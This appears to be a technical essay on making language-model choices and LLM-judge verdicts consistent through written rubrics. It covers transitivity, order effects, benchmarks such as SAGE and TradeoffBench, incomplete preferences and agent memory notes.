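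The rubric should also state any numbers that the calculation needs, because a model that had to supply them itself might not use the same ones every time, and a different number can change the ranking. Astronauts once compared 20 features of a planned lunar station in pairs, and NASA's manual assigned a 2 to each judgment of "more important". Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, repeated the standard calculation for six of the features. Trash removal ranked above the room table when "more important" counted as 2, but below it when "more important" counted as 6. They also proved that calculating the weights with geometric means avoids this kind of reversal.

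### Priority lists and gambles

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, requires more than transitivity. Tak and colleagues tested language models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, which together are enough for the theory to apply. A strict priority list can satisfy transitivity and still violate continuity, which requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

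Suppose there is also a job called A+, which is the same as A but has a 3 for interest. The list that puts pay first ranks A+ above A, and A above B. The model must choose between A for certain and a gamble that gives it A+ with probability *p* and B otherwise. If the model applies the list to average grades, the gamble's grade for pay is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. This is below A's 3 whenever *p* is less than 1, so the model chooses A even when the gamble has a 99.9% chance of giving it A+. At *p* = 1 the gamble is the same as A+, which ranks above A, so no value of *p* makes the gamble and A equally good.

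The model's choices are still transitive, because every gamble has its own average grades and the proof for priority lists applies to those too. However, no set of scores can reproduce these choices. Reading the grades as digits gives scores of 331 for A+, 321 for A and 213 for B, which puts the jobs in the right order, but a model that maximised its average score would accept the gamble whenever *p* was above about 0.92. Any other scores that kept the jobs in this order would also make the model accept the gamble above some value of *p* below 1.

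Whether this is a defect depends on the criteria. Someone might deliberately refuse any extra risk to life in return for more comfort. It is harder to defend turning down an almost certain improvement because of a 0.1% chance of slightly lower pay. Bales found the money pump for continuity missing, so the list does not obviously leave the model open to exploitation.

### Storing scores or scoring again

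So far the grades have been fixed, but a language model may grade the same job differently the second time. The consistency of its order can then depend on whether it reuses its old grades or produces new ones.

If the model scores each job once and the system around it stores the results, later choices only compare stored numbers. The proof for fixed scores then applies, so a cycle is impossible even if the scores are random. For example, if random scoring gives job A 4 points, job B 9 and job C 7, every later choice will follow the order B, C, A. Perfectly transitive choices are therefore no evidence that the model scored the jobs well.

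If the model scores both jobs again for every comparison, neither job has a fixed score, and the proof no longer applies. Suppose the correct scores are 2.3, 1.9 and 1.8, as in the weighted example, and each score the model gives is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. In any pair, the worse job wins only if its score is too high and the other's is too low, which happens 25% of the time. The results for all three pairs are as follows.

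| Result | Score once and store | Score again for each pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct order (A, B, C) | 50% | 42% |
| Another consistent order | 50% | 39% |
| Cycle | 0% | 19% |

Storing the scores removes the cycles, but in this example it makes the correct order only slightly more likely. If B's stored score is too high, the model will overrate B in every later choice. If the model instead rescored the jobs for each choice, its errors would tend to average out over many comparisons. Tversky's analysis of noisy choice applies here. If the chance of picking one option over another depends only on the difference between their underlying scores, the majority of repeated choices will be transitive. A sensible compromise is to score each job several times and store the average.

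Repetition won't help if the model's score for a job depends on what is next to it. A model might give B a lower security score when B appears beside a very safe job, even if the rubric sets a fixed standard. Having the model score each job without seeing the others prevents this. Tversky suggested that people, too, are more likely to evaluate options as wholes when they see them one at a time, and to compare them criterion by criterion when the criteria come up one at a time.

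The proofs hold for judge models and for models choosing for themselves, but storing scores is easier for a judge, which usually has all the texts before it starts. A model choosing for itself will keep encountering options it has never scored. It can add them to a stored order without creating cycles, provided it scores each new one against the same standards and doesn't change the old scores.

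## Experiments in which a model writes its criteria before judging

The most direct test of writing criteria before judging uses SAGE, the benchmark on which even the best judge models contradict themselves in about a quarter of difficult cases. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a judge model write one rubric for each question and use it for every comparison between answers to that question. Inconsistency fell by 16.1% on one measure and 11.0% on another. These gains are modest, and stable criteria may not have caused them.

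### How SAGE measures inconsistency

The benchmark has 650 questions, some from an existing test of judge models and some from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge model compares every pair in both orders, writes out its reasoning, and then picks an answer or declares a tie. That makes 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total.

Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version, so those are much closer in quality. Human experts who compared a sample of the pairs took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy version and 10.4 on the hard one.

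SAGE doesn't check verdicts against human opinion. It only checks whether they fit together, using two measures:

- **Intra-pair instability** is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. A change from a win to a tie counts.
- **Total order violation** is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before all the verdicts on a question fitted one ranking, with ties allowed.

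Suppose two judges each compare three answers, which takes six verdicts.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C | Instability | Order violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | A both times | B both times | C once, A once | 1/3 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | A both times | B both times | C both times | 0 | 2 |

Changing Judge 1's one vote for C gives the ranking A, B, C. Judge 2 gives the same verdict both times it compares a pair, but its choices form a cycle, and breaking the cycle requires reversing both verdicts on one pair.

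Judge 1 has no cycle that survives a change in presentation order, yet its total order violation is 1. Any pair with conflicting verdicts adds at least 1, because a ranking can agree with only one of the two verdicts. Total order violation therefore mixes order effects with failures of transitivity, and order effects usually contribute more. On the easy version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unstable on 7.2% of pairs, or 1.08 pairs per question, and its total order violation was 1.09.

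Feng and colleagues first tested 13 judges without rubrics, all models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the hard version, with an instability of 25%, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with 57%. In their summary, the researchers list GPT-5 and Gemini among the judges that fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but their table gives GPT-5-Chat an instability of 44%.

### What the rubric changed

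The rubric experiment used the hard version and apparently only one judge, gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model that produced the Moral Machine cycle. Its instability fell from 42.7% to 35.8% and its order violation from 6.73 to 5.99. The reported reductions of 16.1% and 11.0% match a comparison with the model's lowest reasoning setting. Compared with its highest setting, they are about 14% and 9%.

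The judge's average number of unstable pairs per question fell from 6.4 to 5.4 out of 15, so more than a third of its verdicts still depended on which answer came first. Three of the 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, were more stable without a rubric than this judge was with one, so switching to one of them would have helped more.

People are not very consistent on these questions either. When 20 graduate students judged a sample of the hard pairs, their instability was 33%. But different students saw the two orders of each pair, so that figure includes disagreement between people. It therefore isn't a fair target for a single judge.

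### Whether shifting criteria were the cause

Feng and colleagues say the rubric helps by reducing what they call situational preference, where a judge uses different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. A judge might reward accuracy in one comparison and clarity in the next, just as the academic with three job offers switched between prestige and salary. A fixed rubric should prevent this switching, so they take the improvement as proof that the judge had been doing it.

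Their two measures don't support this conclusion well. Intra-pair instability compares the judge's verdicts on the same two answers shown in both orders. If the judge's criteria depended only on which answers it was comparing, swapping the order wouldn't change the verdict. Situational preference should therefore mainly cause failures of transitivity across pairs, yet the larger improvement was in instability.

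The fall in order violation doesn't show fewer failures of transitivity either, because all of it comes from fewer order reversals. Without the rubric, the 6.4 unstable pairs account for at least 6.4 of the 6.7 violations per question. With it, the 5.4 unstable pairs account for at least 5.4 of the 6.0. The remainder, which order effects alone cannot explain, rose from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some rise is expected, because an unstable pair adds the same number of violations whichever way it is ranked, so a ranking with fewer unstable pairs has less freedom to avoid other violations.

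A broader version of the hypothesis could still be true despite this. The judge may choose its criteria anew each time it writes an explanation, perhaps influenced by whichever answer it reads first. Its criteria could then change when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order, and a fixed rubric would help.

Another of the study's experiments gives this some support. When Feng and colleagues told the judges to give a verdict without explaining it, DeepSeek-V3's instability on the hard version fell from 47% to 35%, a larger drop than the rubric produced in gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o mini's fell from 50% to 42%. A judge that writes no explanation has fewer chances to introduce a new consideration. However, Qwen3-30B's instability rose from 41% to 65%, so writing an explanation evidently makes some judges more stable and others less so.

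### Rival explanations and missing controls

The evidence mostly suggests that the rubric didn't help simply by giving the judge more time to reason. Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning only reduced its instability from 42.7% to 41.6%, and the medium setting did slightly better than the high one. If extra reasoning does explain the rubric's effect, the subject of that reasoning must matter rather than the amount.

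Less random error is another possible explanation, but there was little to remove. Feng and colleagues had a judge compare 800 pairs 20 times each and concluded that a verdict matches the judge's most common one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, chance alone would make the two orders disagree on about 6% of pairs (1 − 0.97²). The rubric reduced instability by 6.9 percentage points, which is more than removing all the random error could achieve if gpt-oss-120b is as steady as that judge. Most of the instability more likely came from a systematic bias towards one position.

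The rubric may have made the judge rely on something easy to detect, and this possibility matters most for the remedy. A judge whose rubric was "Choose the longer answer" would score almost perfectly on both measures, and one that called every pair a tie would score perfectly. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the judge declared ties with the rubric or whether its verdicts became more accurate.

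They do argue that consistency is a good proxy for accuracy. Across the 13 judges, the rank correlation between the SAGE measures and error rates on two benchmarks with known answers was between 0.79 and 0.89. But this correlation is across different models, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. It doesn't show that making one model more consistent makes it more accurate. Reversing verdicts to remove cycles didn't bring Gupta and Kumar's judges closer to human rankings.

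The rubric's wording could also affect verdicts in ways that its criteria don't justify. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) observes that researchers usually treat rubrics as instructions, but that the text might also hint at a verdict regardless of what the answer contains. Language models often respond to superficial cues in wording. If a rubric supplies such a cue for every pair, verdicts could agree because of the cue rather than the criteria.

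Several control experiments would separate these explanations:

- The judge writes a new rubric for every pair. If the gain remains, writing criteria helps but keeping them fixed does not matter.
- The judge receives a rubric for an unrelated question. If the gain remains, the content of the rubric does not matter.
- The judge writes equally long notes on the question without stating any criteria. If the gain remains, thinking about the question first is enough.

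Feng and colleagues report none of these. Their closest test compares alternative prompts on Qwen3-4B, including one that lists criteria such as accuracy and clarity. The list made no material difference. The standard prompt already includes similar criteria in a sentence, so even the judge without a rubric had some criteria. It lacked a standard specific to the question, and perhaps a rule for trade-offs, if the rubrics the model wrote contained one.

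### Remedies that need no rubric

The same study tested several other ways to make judges more consistent. The table gives intra-pair instability on the hard version.

| Remedy | Judge | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rubric per question | gpt-oss-120b, apparently | 42.7% | 35.8% |
| High instead of low reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | 42.7% | 41.6% |
| Panel of three strong judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best member, alone before | 25.0% | 24.5% |
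| Debate between copies of one model | Qwen3-4B | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Training on examples of judgments | Llama 3.1 8B, which became Skywork-Critic | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Panels, which combine the verdicts of different models, improved on their best member by up to 15% on the easy version and by 2% to 4% on the hard one.

Debate usually increased instability. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B's instability was 52% with debate and 41% with explanations but no debate. Debate appeared to help because the baseline was the run in which the model could not explain its verdicts, where instability was 65%.

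Feng and colleagues suggest that debate fails partly because of anchoring. In one transcript, the first speaker wrongly claims that the Chicxulub asteroid impact produced no tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other speakers accept the claim and build on it, and the group rejects the better answer. A rubric also comes first and shapes the judgments that follow, so a mistaken criterion could produce consistent verdicts that are all wrong. Neither SAGE measure would detect this.

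Training improved five of the six specialised judges by 21% to 35% and made the sixth worse. But these models had low stability before training, and none became more stable than gpt-oss-120b was without a rubric.

A different approach changes how verdicts are read rather than how the judge reaches them. The usual way to handle order effects is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the answers conflict. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use the probabilities behind the two verdicts instead. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities:

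| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shown first | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| B shown first | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Sum | 100 | 15 | 85 |

The judge picks A in one order and B in the other, so the usual method records a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders and picks A, which has the largest sum. The sum is the same whichever order comes first, so the result can't depend on the order.

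The researchers then counted how many sets of five answers contained at least one violation of transitivity. The share fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o, and from 54.7% to 17.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. These reductions of about 70% can't be compared directly with the rubric's 11%. Most of the violations were chains of ties that ended in a win, like those that Brocai and Becker found. TrustJudge removes most of the many such chains that the usual method creates.

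Accuracy rose as well, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. Part of this gain may also come from removing ties, since the researchers counted a tie as an error whenever the reference verdict was not a tie.

For a user mainly worried about order effects, combining probabilities works better than a rubric. It eliminates order effects from the final verdict, whereas they still affected 36% of pairs after the rubric. But it requires access to the model's probabilities and can't remove cycles caused by shifting criteria.

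A researcher could also test situational preference by combining the two orders first, then counting cycles with and without a fixed rubric. This would keep order effects from obscuring the result.

### Scoring separately or comparing side by side

The proofs for fixed scores support using a rubric to score each answer separately, storing the scores and comparing them later. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a popular version in which the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. This avoids both direct comparison and the difficulty of using a numerical scale consistently. Ranking the answers by how many criteria they meet guarantees a transitive order, although the judge may still favour its own writing.

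A transitive order can still be a poor one, and separate scoring seems to come at a cost in accuracy. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested judges on pairs of computer programs that people had already compared. The programs included websites, games and diagrams, for which people care about more than whether the code runs. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to predict whether people preferred one program or considered the two equal. It got these results on 3,785 pairs:

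| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No rubric | 60.4% |
| Rubric, each program scored separately (five methods) | 48.1% to 55.0% |
| Rubric, programs compared on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

All five methods of separate scoring did worse than using no rubric. The best of them and the criterion-by-criterion comparison were versions of the same procedure, so most of the 6.8-point difference between them probably comes from seeing the programs side by side. For example, two programs may both satisfy "The layout is clear" even though one is plainly clearer, and a judge that sees only one program at a time can easily miss this.

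Separate scores and direct comparisons often disagree in other tasks too. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent model on this test in SAGE, and the answer it scored higher also won the direct comparison in 78% of easy cases but only 42% of hard ones. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to coarse scales, on which answers of different quality can both get a 4. For Llama 3.1 70B, switching from a five-point scale to a 100-point one and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced disagreements from 23% to 15%. A rubric that relies on stored scores should therefore use a fine scale, even though this doesn't make its order any more transitive.

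Comparing the programs criterion by criterion gained only 1.4 points over using no rubric, or about 53 of the 3,785 pairs. Breaking tied criteria into narrower ones added another 0.4 points.

Most of the remaining improvement came from information about what people like. Li and colleagues had another model study cases in which the judge's reasoning differed from human votes, then write guidance for the judge. Without separate criteria, this guidance raised the judge's accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 60.4% to 64.4%. With criteria but no guidance, accuracy reached only 62.2%.

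Order effects persisted even when the judge considered one criterion at a time. CriterAlign tests each criterion in both orders and discards any criterion whose verdict changes. Adding this step raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.6%.

The study provides little evidence about whether a fixed rule makes choices consistent, because its criteria aren't fixed. The model writes them for each pair after seeing both programs, and a final judge decides how to weigh them. The criteria or the trade-offs can therefore change between pairs, which SAGE's single rubric was supposed to prevent. This flexibility may also be why comparison predicts human votes better, if people's priorities depend on what they are comparing.

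A compromise between separate scoring and direct comparison would be to compare every pair on each criterion and then fit one stored score per option to the results. That would keep the order transitive while using differences that only direct comparison reveals.

### Applying the results to a model's own choices

In all these experiments, models judge other models' answers, which makes a rubric easier to write. A request such as "Summarise this article in 200 words" already implies most of the criteria, including length and accuracy. The SAGE judge only had to write them out, whereas a model making its own choices has no such request to start from.

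Each SAGE rubric also covered only six answers to one question. A rule for a model's own choices would have to cover many kinds of option, including some the model did not account for when it wrote the rule. It would probably have to be vaguer, and the gain could be smaller than gpt-oss-120b's.

The reduction in order effects is the result most likely to carry over to Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons, which showed large order effects. Their 21 pairs could be used to test this directly. Each model would write one rule for ranking violations, then make all 21 choices in both orders with that rule in view. Repeating the choices with no rule, with a new rule for each pair, and with an irrelevant text of the same length would show whether a fixed rule reduces cycles as well as order reversals.

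## What happens when the written rule does not settle the case

A written rule can make choices consistent only if it decides them, and a list of criteria often doesn't. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* illustrates this with two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A describes walking and taking the bus, while answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four pass/fail criteria but no rule for trading them off against each other, so many sets of weights fit it, including the two below.

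| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. A judge that picks either answer has added a premise of its own. If it doesn't state that premise, the researchers call the verdict "silent value completion". The term describes the output, not what goes on inside the model.

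### How often a list leaves a choice open

Without a trade-off rule, a list of criteria settles a choice only when one option dominates the other, meaning it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria are unrelated and never tie, the chance that all *k* of them favour the same option is 2 × (1/2)^*k*, which is 25% for three criteria, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. A longer list therefore leaves more choices unsettled. Adding a criterion can settle an open choice only if the options tie on every existing criterion.

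Criteria often favor the same option. In HUMAINE, a dataset of human comparisons between AI models on four criteria, one side dominated in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Criteria for choosing jobs and flights probably conflict more often, because the better options usually cost more or require more.

### How judges fill the gap

The same researchers built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges leave conflicts open when told to. It contains pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying which of 66 and 11 is larger. The five pass/fail criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word.

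In the main experiment, the judges saw only which answer each criterion favoured, if either, and not the answers themselves, so they could not misjudge the answers. Their instructions were to pick an answer that dominated, call the pair equal if every criterion tied, and declare it undetermined if the criteria conflicted, without using weights, priorities or majority votes.

Six open-weight models, all running without reasoning, correctly handled all 2,566 pairs with a dominant answer and all 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, however, they picked a winner at rates ranging from 9% for Mistral Small 24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

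The researchers then swapped the order of the two answers in each pair. The six models had picked 2,233 winners in total, and only 577 of these choices stayed the same after the swap. All 577 were for the answer that won on more criteria, which is how a majority rule would decide, although the instructions had forbidden that rule. When the two answers won on equally many criteria, no choice stayed the same.

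Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models judged every possible pattern of results on five criteria, in both orders and three formats. With reasoning on, they picked a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts, compared with 2,075 with reasoning off. In one of the two, Qwen3-8B missed a criterion. In the other, EXAONE 4.0 32B wrote that the criteria split four to one, then picked the option that was better on four.

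But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, read the full texts of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, which made 400 conflicts. When the prompt contained the rule about conflicts, the model left all 400 undecided. When the prompt gave no trade-off rule but still allowed "undetermined" as an answer, the model picked a winner in 176. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of all the conflicts, it did not state the premise behind its choice, and in 52 of the 119 it gave no explanation. Its choices again followed the majority of criteria whenever there was one. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference between them.

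The model stated its premise more often when judging longer, open-ended answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It picked a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported and stated its premise in 29 of them. Stating a premise makes a verdict easier to check, but two verdicts can still be inconsistent if the premise changes between them.

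A model can also find no conflict where people do, so it sees no trade-off to make. Even with the explicit rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgments of MultiPref pairs on which four human raters had all found a conflict. In those 16 judgments, the model had found no conflict between the criteria, so its choices followed the rule given its own assessment.

### Context dependence through the gaps

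When the written rule doesn't settle a case, a model's choices can be inconsistent because whatever it uses to decide tends to vary with the context. A model that resolves every conflict between criteria the same way can still be consistent. For example, a judge that always followed the majority of pass/fail criteria would produce a consistent order, although the same method can cause cycles when the criteria have more than two grades.

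Mistral picked the majority's favourite in some conflicts, but only when that answer came first, so none of its choices held when the order was swapped. GLM-4-9B picked the first answer in both orders in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. The format also affected how often Qwen3-8B picked a winner with reasoning off. It did so in 79% of conflicts when words showed which answer each criterion favoured, 28% when signed numbers did, and 8% when a table did.

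A model can follow a rubric nearly everywhere it applies and still choose inconsistently. People normally give a judge a rubric and ask which answer is better, without telling it to leave conflicts open. Under a prompt like that, the six models chose the dominant answer at least 95% of the time when there was one. But swapping the order of the answers changed 22% to 65% of verdicts, depending on the model, and reversing the list of criteria changed 8% to 17%. These figures exclude changes that also occurred when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Most of the changes probably came from conflicts, since the models were accurate on the other pairs. No fixed set of weights could explain the models' choices in conflicts. The researchers had to discard at least 13% of one model's choices, and 32% of another's, before any set fitted the rest.

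Adding a third option can have a similar effect. Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (2012) models a chooser who takes an option if nothing on offer beats it and it beats something else on offer. Suppose a rule doesn't settle the choice between jobs A and B. Now add A−, which is job A with lower pay. The rule ranks A above A− but doesn't rank A− against B, so A beats something and B doesn't, and the chooser takes A. The rule still doesn't rank A against B, but adding a job that nobody would take has led the chooser to pick A. Gerasimou offers this as an account of human choice, but a language model with a gap in its rule could choose the same way.

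### Ways to close the gaps

A priority list settles every case except when options tie on every criterion, and its author only has to rank the criteria. But it makes an extreme trade-off at every step. If pay comes first, a job that pays one dollar more a year wins, however much less interesting or secure it is.

The finer the grades, the less often a priority list gets past its top criterion. If grades are independent and evenly spread, two jobs tie on a three-grade criterion a third of the time, so the top criterion decides two-thirds of choices. With 100 grades, it decides 99% of them. Fine scales help a judge with stored scores, but they would make a priority list almost always depend on one criterion.

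Numerical weights let several small advantages outweigh a large one, but someone has to choose them. A model may not choose them reliably, because Ford and colleagues found that the exchange rates a model gives depend on the question. Equal weights aren't a neutral default. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong answer about the capital of France that beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Splitting one criterion into three overlapping ones also triples its influence.

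A more cautious rule limits how much each criterion can weigh and picks a winner only if every weighting within those limits gives the same result. Its verdicts cannot form a cycle, because each of those weightings is a fixed-score rule. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tried this on the HUMAINE data, with each of the four criteria weighing between 20% and 40%. If three criteria favor one side and the fourth favors the other, the side with three wins, because they weigh at least 60% together. If two favor one side, one favors the other, and the fourth is tied, each side can have 40% of the weight, so the rule doesn't pick a winner. The limits settled another 2.5% of comparisons, but 3.9% of the new verdicts went against the person's overall preference, compared with 0.9% where one side dominated.

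Comparing two criteria at a time may be easier for a model than weighting them all at once. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare every pair of criteria for each user request, in both orders. If it picked the same criterion as more important both times, they counted that criterion a fixed number of times as much as the other. Otherwise, they counted the two equally. They then used Saaty's method from the Analytic Hierarchy Process to turn these comparisons into weights. Because the model compared criteria rather than options, adding an option could not change the weights.

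On six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking the model for all the weights at once gave results between 0.9 points worse and 0.8 points better than equal weights. The researchers chose two of their method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated its results.

The comparisons can themselves form a cycle, which no weights can reproduce. The method therefore asks the model to reconsider and keeps the new comparisons only if they are more consistent. Even before any reconsideration, it already takes 90 queries for ten criteria and 380 for twenty. The weights also apply to only one request, whereas a model's own rule would need weights that suit many kinds of choice.

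Reference cases work in the opposite direction, because the weights are inferred from a few decided conflicts. In the example of the three jobs, the grades for pay, interest and security were 3, 2 and 1 for A; 2, 1 and 3 for B; and 1, 3 and 2 for C.

- Choosing A over B means that one point of pay plus one of interest outweighs two points of security. Since the weights add up to 1, security must weigh less than 1/3.
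- Choosing B over C means, by the same reasoning, that interest must weigh less than 1/3.
- Pay must then weigh more than 1/3, which is exactly what A needs to beat C.

The two decided cases settle the third in the direction that transitivity requires. If the author had also chosen C over A, all three weights would have to be below 1/3, which is impossible. The contradiction would be apparent before anyone used the rule.

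*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested this method on 80 people from MultiPref, using up to four past cases of conflict from each person. No weights fitted two people's answers. The cases settled only 110 of 4,847 later comparisons beyond those with a dominant answer, and 16 of the 106 verdicts that the researchers could check were wrong. With up to eight cases per person, no weights fitted four people's answers, and the number of additional comparisons settled fell to 98.

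A model could also add cases to its written rule as it met them. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, describe a chooser who learns to order more pairs over time, without revising earlier ones, until the order is complete. The final order can differ depending on how the learning goes. If a model's early choices merely reflected which option was presented first, a rule built this way would preserve those arbitrary choices.

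### The case for leaving gaps open

Closing every gap in a written rule assumes that every pair of options has an answer. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, offers a test that separates indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. A person who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. A rule that recorded the egg and the album as a tie would pick the egg once the dollar was added, even if the person still couldn't choose.

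Other, more ordinary reasons include options with unclear properties, lack of time and the amount of computation required, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality does not require complete preferences.

The usual objection to gaps in an agent's preferences is that others can exploit them. Suppose an agent has job A, prefers it to job A−, and can't compare job B with either. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with a job it likes less than the one it had. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* includes an argument of this kind for the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms, including transitivity, assume completeness, so a lot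 depends on whether the argument for completeness succeeds.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences, unlike the stamp collector's, don't compel it to make both swaps. It can adopt the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would refuse to trade B for A−. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops this reply formally, with a choice rule meant to keep the agent from any sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off.

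A language model could follow Thornley's policy only if it had a record of the options it had turned down. A stored list of criteria doesn't include that record, so the system around the model would have to add each option the model turns down to the text.

Uncertainty creates another difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box seems better, because the boxes were equally good before the dollar was added. But depending on how the coin landed, the choice is either between the egg with a dollar and the album or between the album with a dollar and the egg, and the chooser has no preference in either case. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that incomplete preferences lead to violations of transitivity if one accepts that an option that never does worse than another should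 not rank below it. It also argues, against Thornley and Petersen, that such preferences leave an agent open to money pumps.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when the range of outcomes is rich enough, an agent with incomplete preferences must give up one of two plausible principles. One is independence, the expected-utility axiom that mixing the same third gamble into two gambles should not change which is better. The other is that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's outcomes.

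### Acting without a verdict

A model choosing for itself often can't declare a pair of options undetermined, as a judge can, because doing nothing also has consequences. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that an agent needs complete preferences to be able to choose actions. Thornley calls "The agent has to choose something" a bad argument for completeness, because an agent can pick arbitrarily between options without valuing them equally. He is right about preferences, but the consistency of a model's choices depends on what it does, so the policy it uses when the rule doesn't settle the case matters as much as the rule.

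The same disagreement appears in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. John Wentworth objects that an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will from then on behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that one choice reveals little about what the agent prefers. An agent offered A, B and A+ (a slightly better version of A) may take B today and A+ tomorrow, so it does not prefer B to A+. It is not indifferent between them either, because it would then have to prefer B to A, which it doesn't. This is a good argument that the agent's preferences have a gap, but it won't satisfy a user who wanted the same choice on both days.

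Using a fixed order of options to settle cases the rule leaves open doesn't guarantee consistency, although it works for ties. Suppose the rule ranks A+ above A but can't compare B with either, and the model settles open cases by the order A, B, A+. It then chooses A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, which is a cycle.

To avoid this, the model can pick one weighting that the rule allows and use it for every case the rule leaves open. That weighting gives the same answers as the rule in the cases the rule settles, so all the model's choices are consistent with a single fixed score, as long as ties are broken in a fixed order. The model can also record which choices it made this way, so that a user can overrule them without rewriting the rest of the rule.

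## Whether a model applies the rule when it consults it later

A written rule that settles every case has no effect unless the model follows it. The model has to reopen the text, understand each criterion, assess the options and combine the assessments as the rule says, and models make mistakes at each step. Reasoning models now do the last step well when the prompt contains all the information needed, but a rule's numbering and layout still affect how they apply it.

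### Reopening the notes

A rule stored in a file has no effect until something brings it back into the prompt. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, using agents whose tasks were too long for the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. When the context was nearly full, the agent had to save a note about its progress to a file, and the system then cleared the context. Afterwards the agent saw only the file's path. Unless it opened the file, it continued without the note.

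To test how much the notes mattered, the researchers stopped agents at the first clearing and continued each task in three ways: with the agent's own notes, with notes from another task, or with none. Agents did best with their own notes, worse with another task's and worst with none. Another task's notes may have helped because some of their advice applied to both tasks. Such overlap could do harm with stored preferences, because a rule for choosing flights might seem just as usable to a model choosing a hotel. Nothing in this experiment suggests that an agent would notice the difference.

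The way a system stores notes affects how much agents use them. Memory operations made up 21.6% of the agent's actions with ordinary files, which models know well from training, compared to 7.8% for six special memory tools and 5.9% for a procedure that compresses the conversation. These figures count writing as well as reading, so they don't show how often an agent went back to a particular note.

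One of the five kinds of task resembles using a written rule. The agent buys six products for a customer, and the system clears the conversation between purchases. A later purchase can depend on a preference from an earlier one, such as the colour of a phone case that the customer liked. In some versions the customer changes their mind, or the useful record sits among outdated and irrelevant ones. The agent succeeds only if all six purchases are right. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, completed 77% of the sequences before, and all of them after, training in which a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored everything it wrote, including its notes. The larger model completed all of them without this training.

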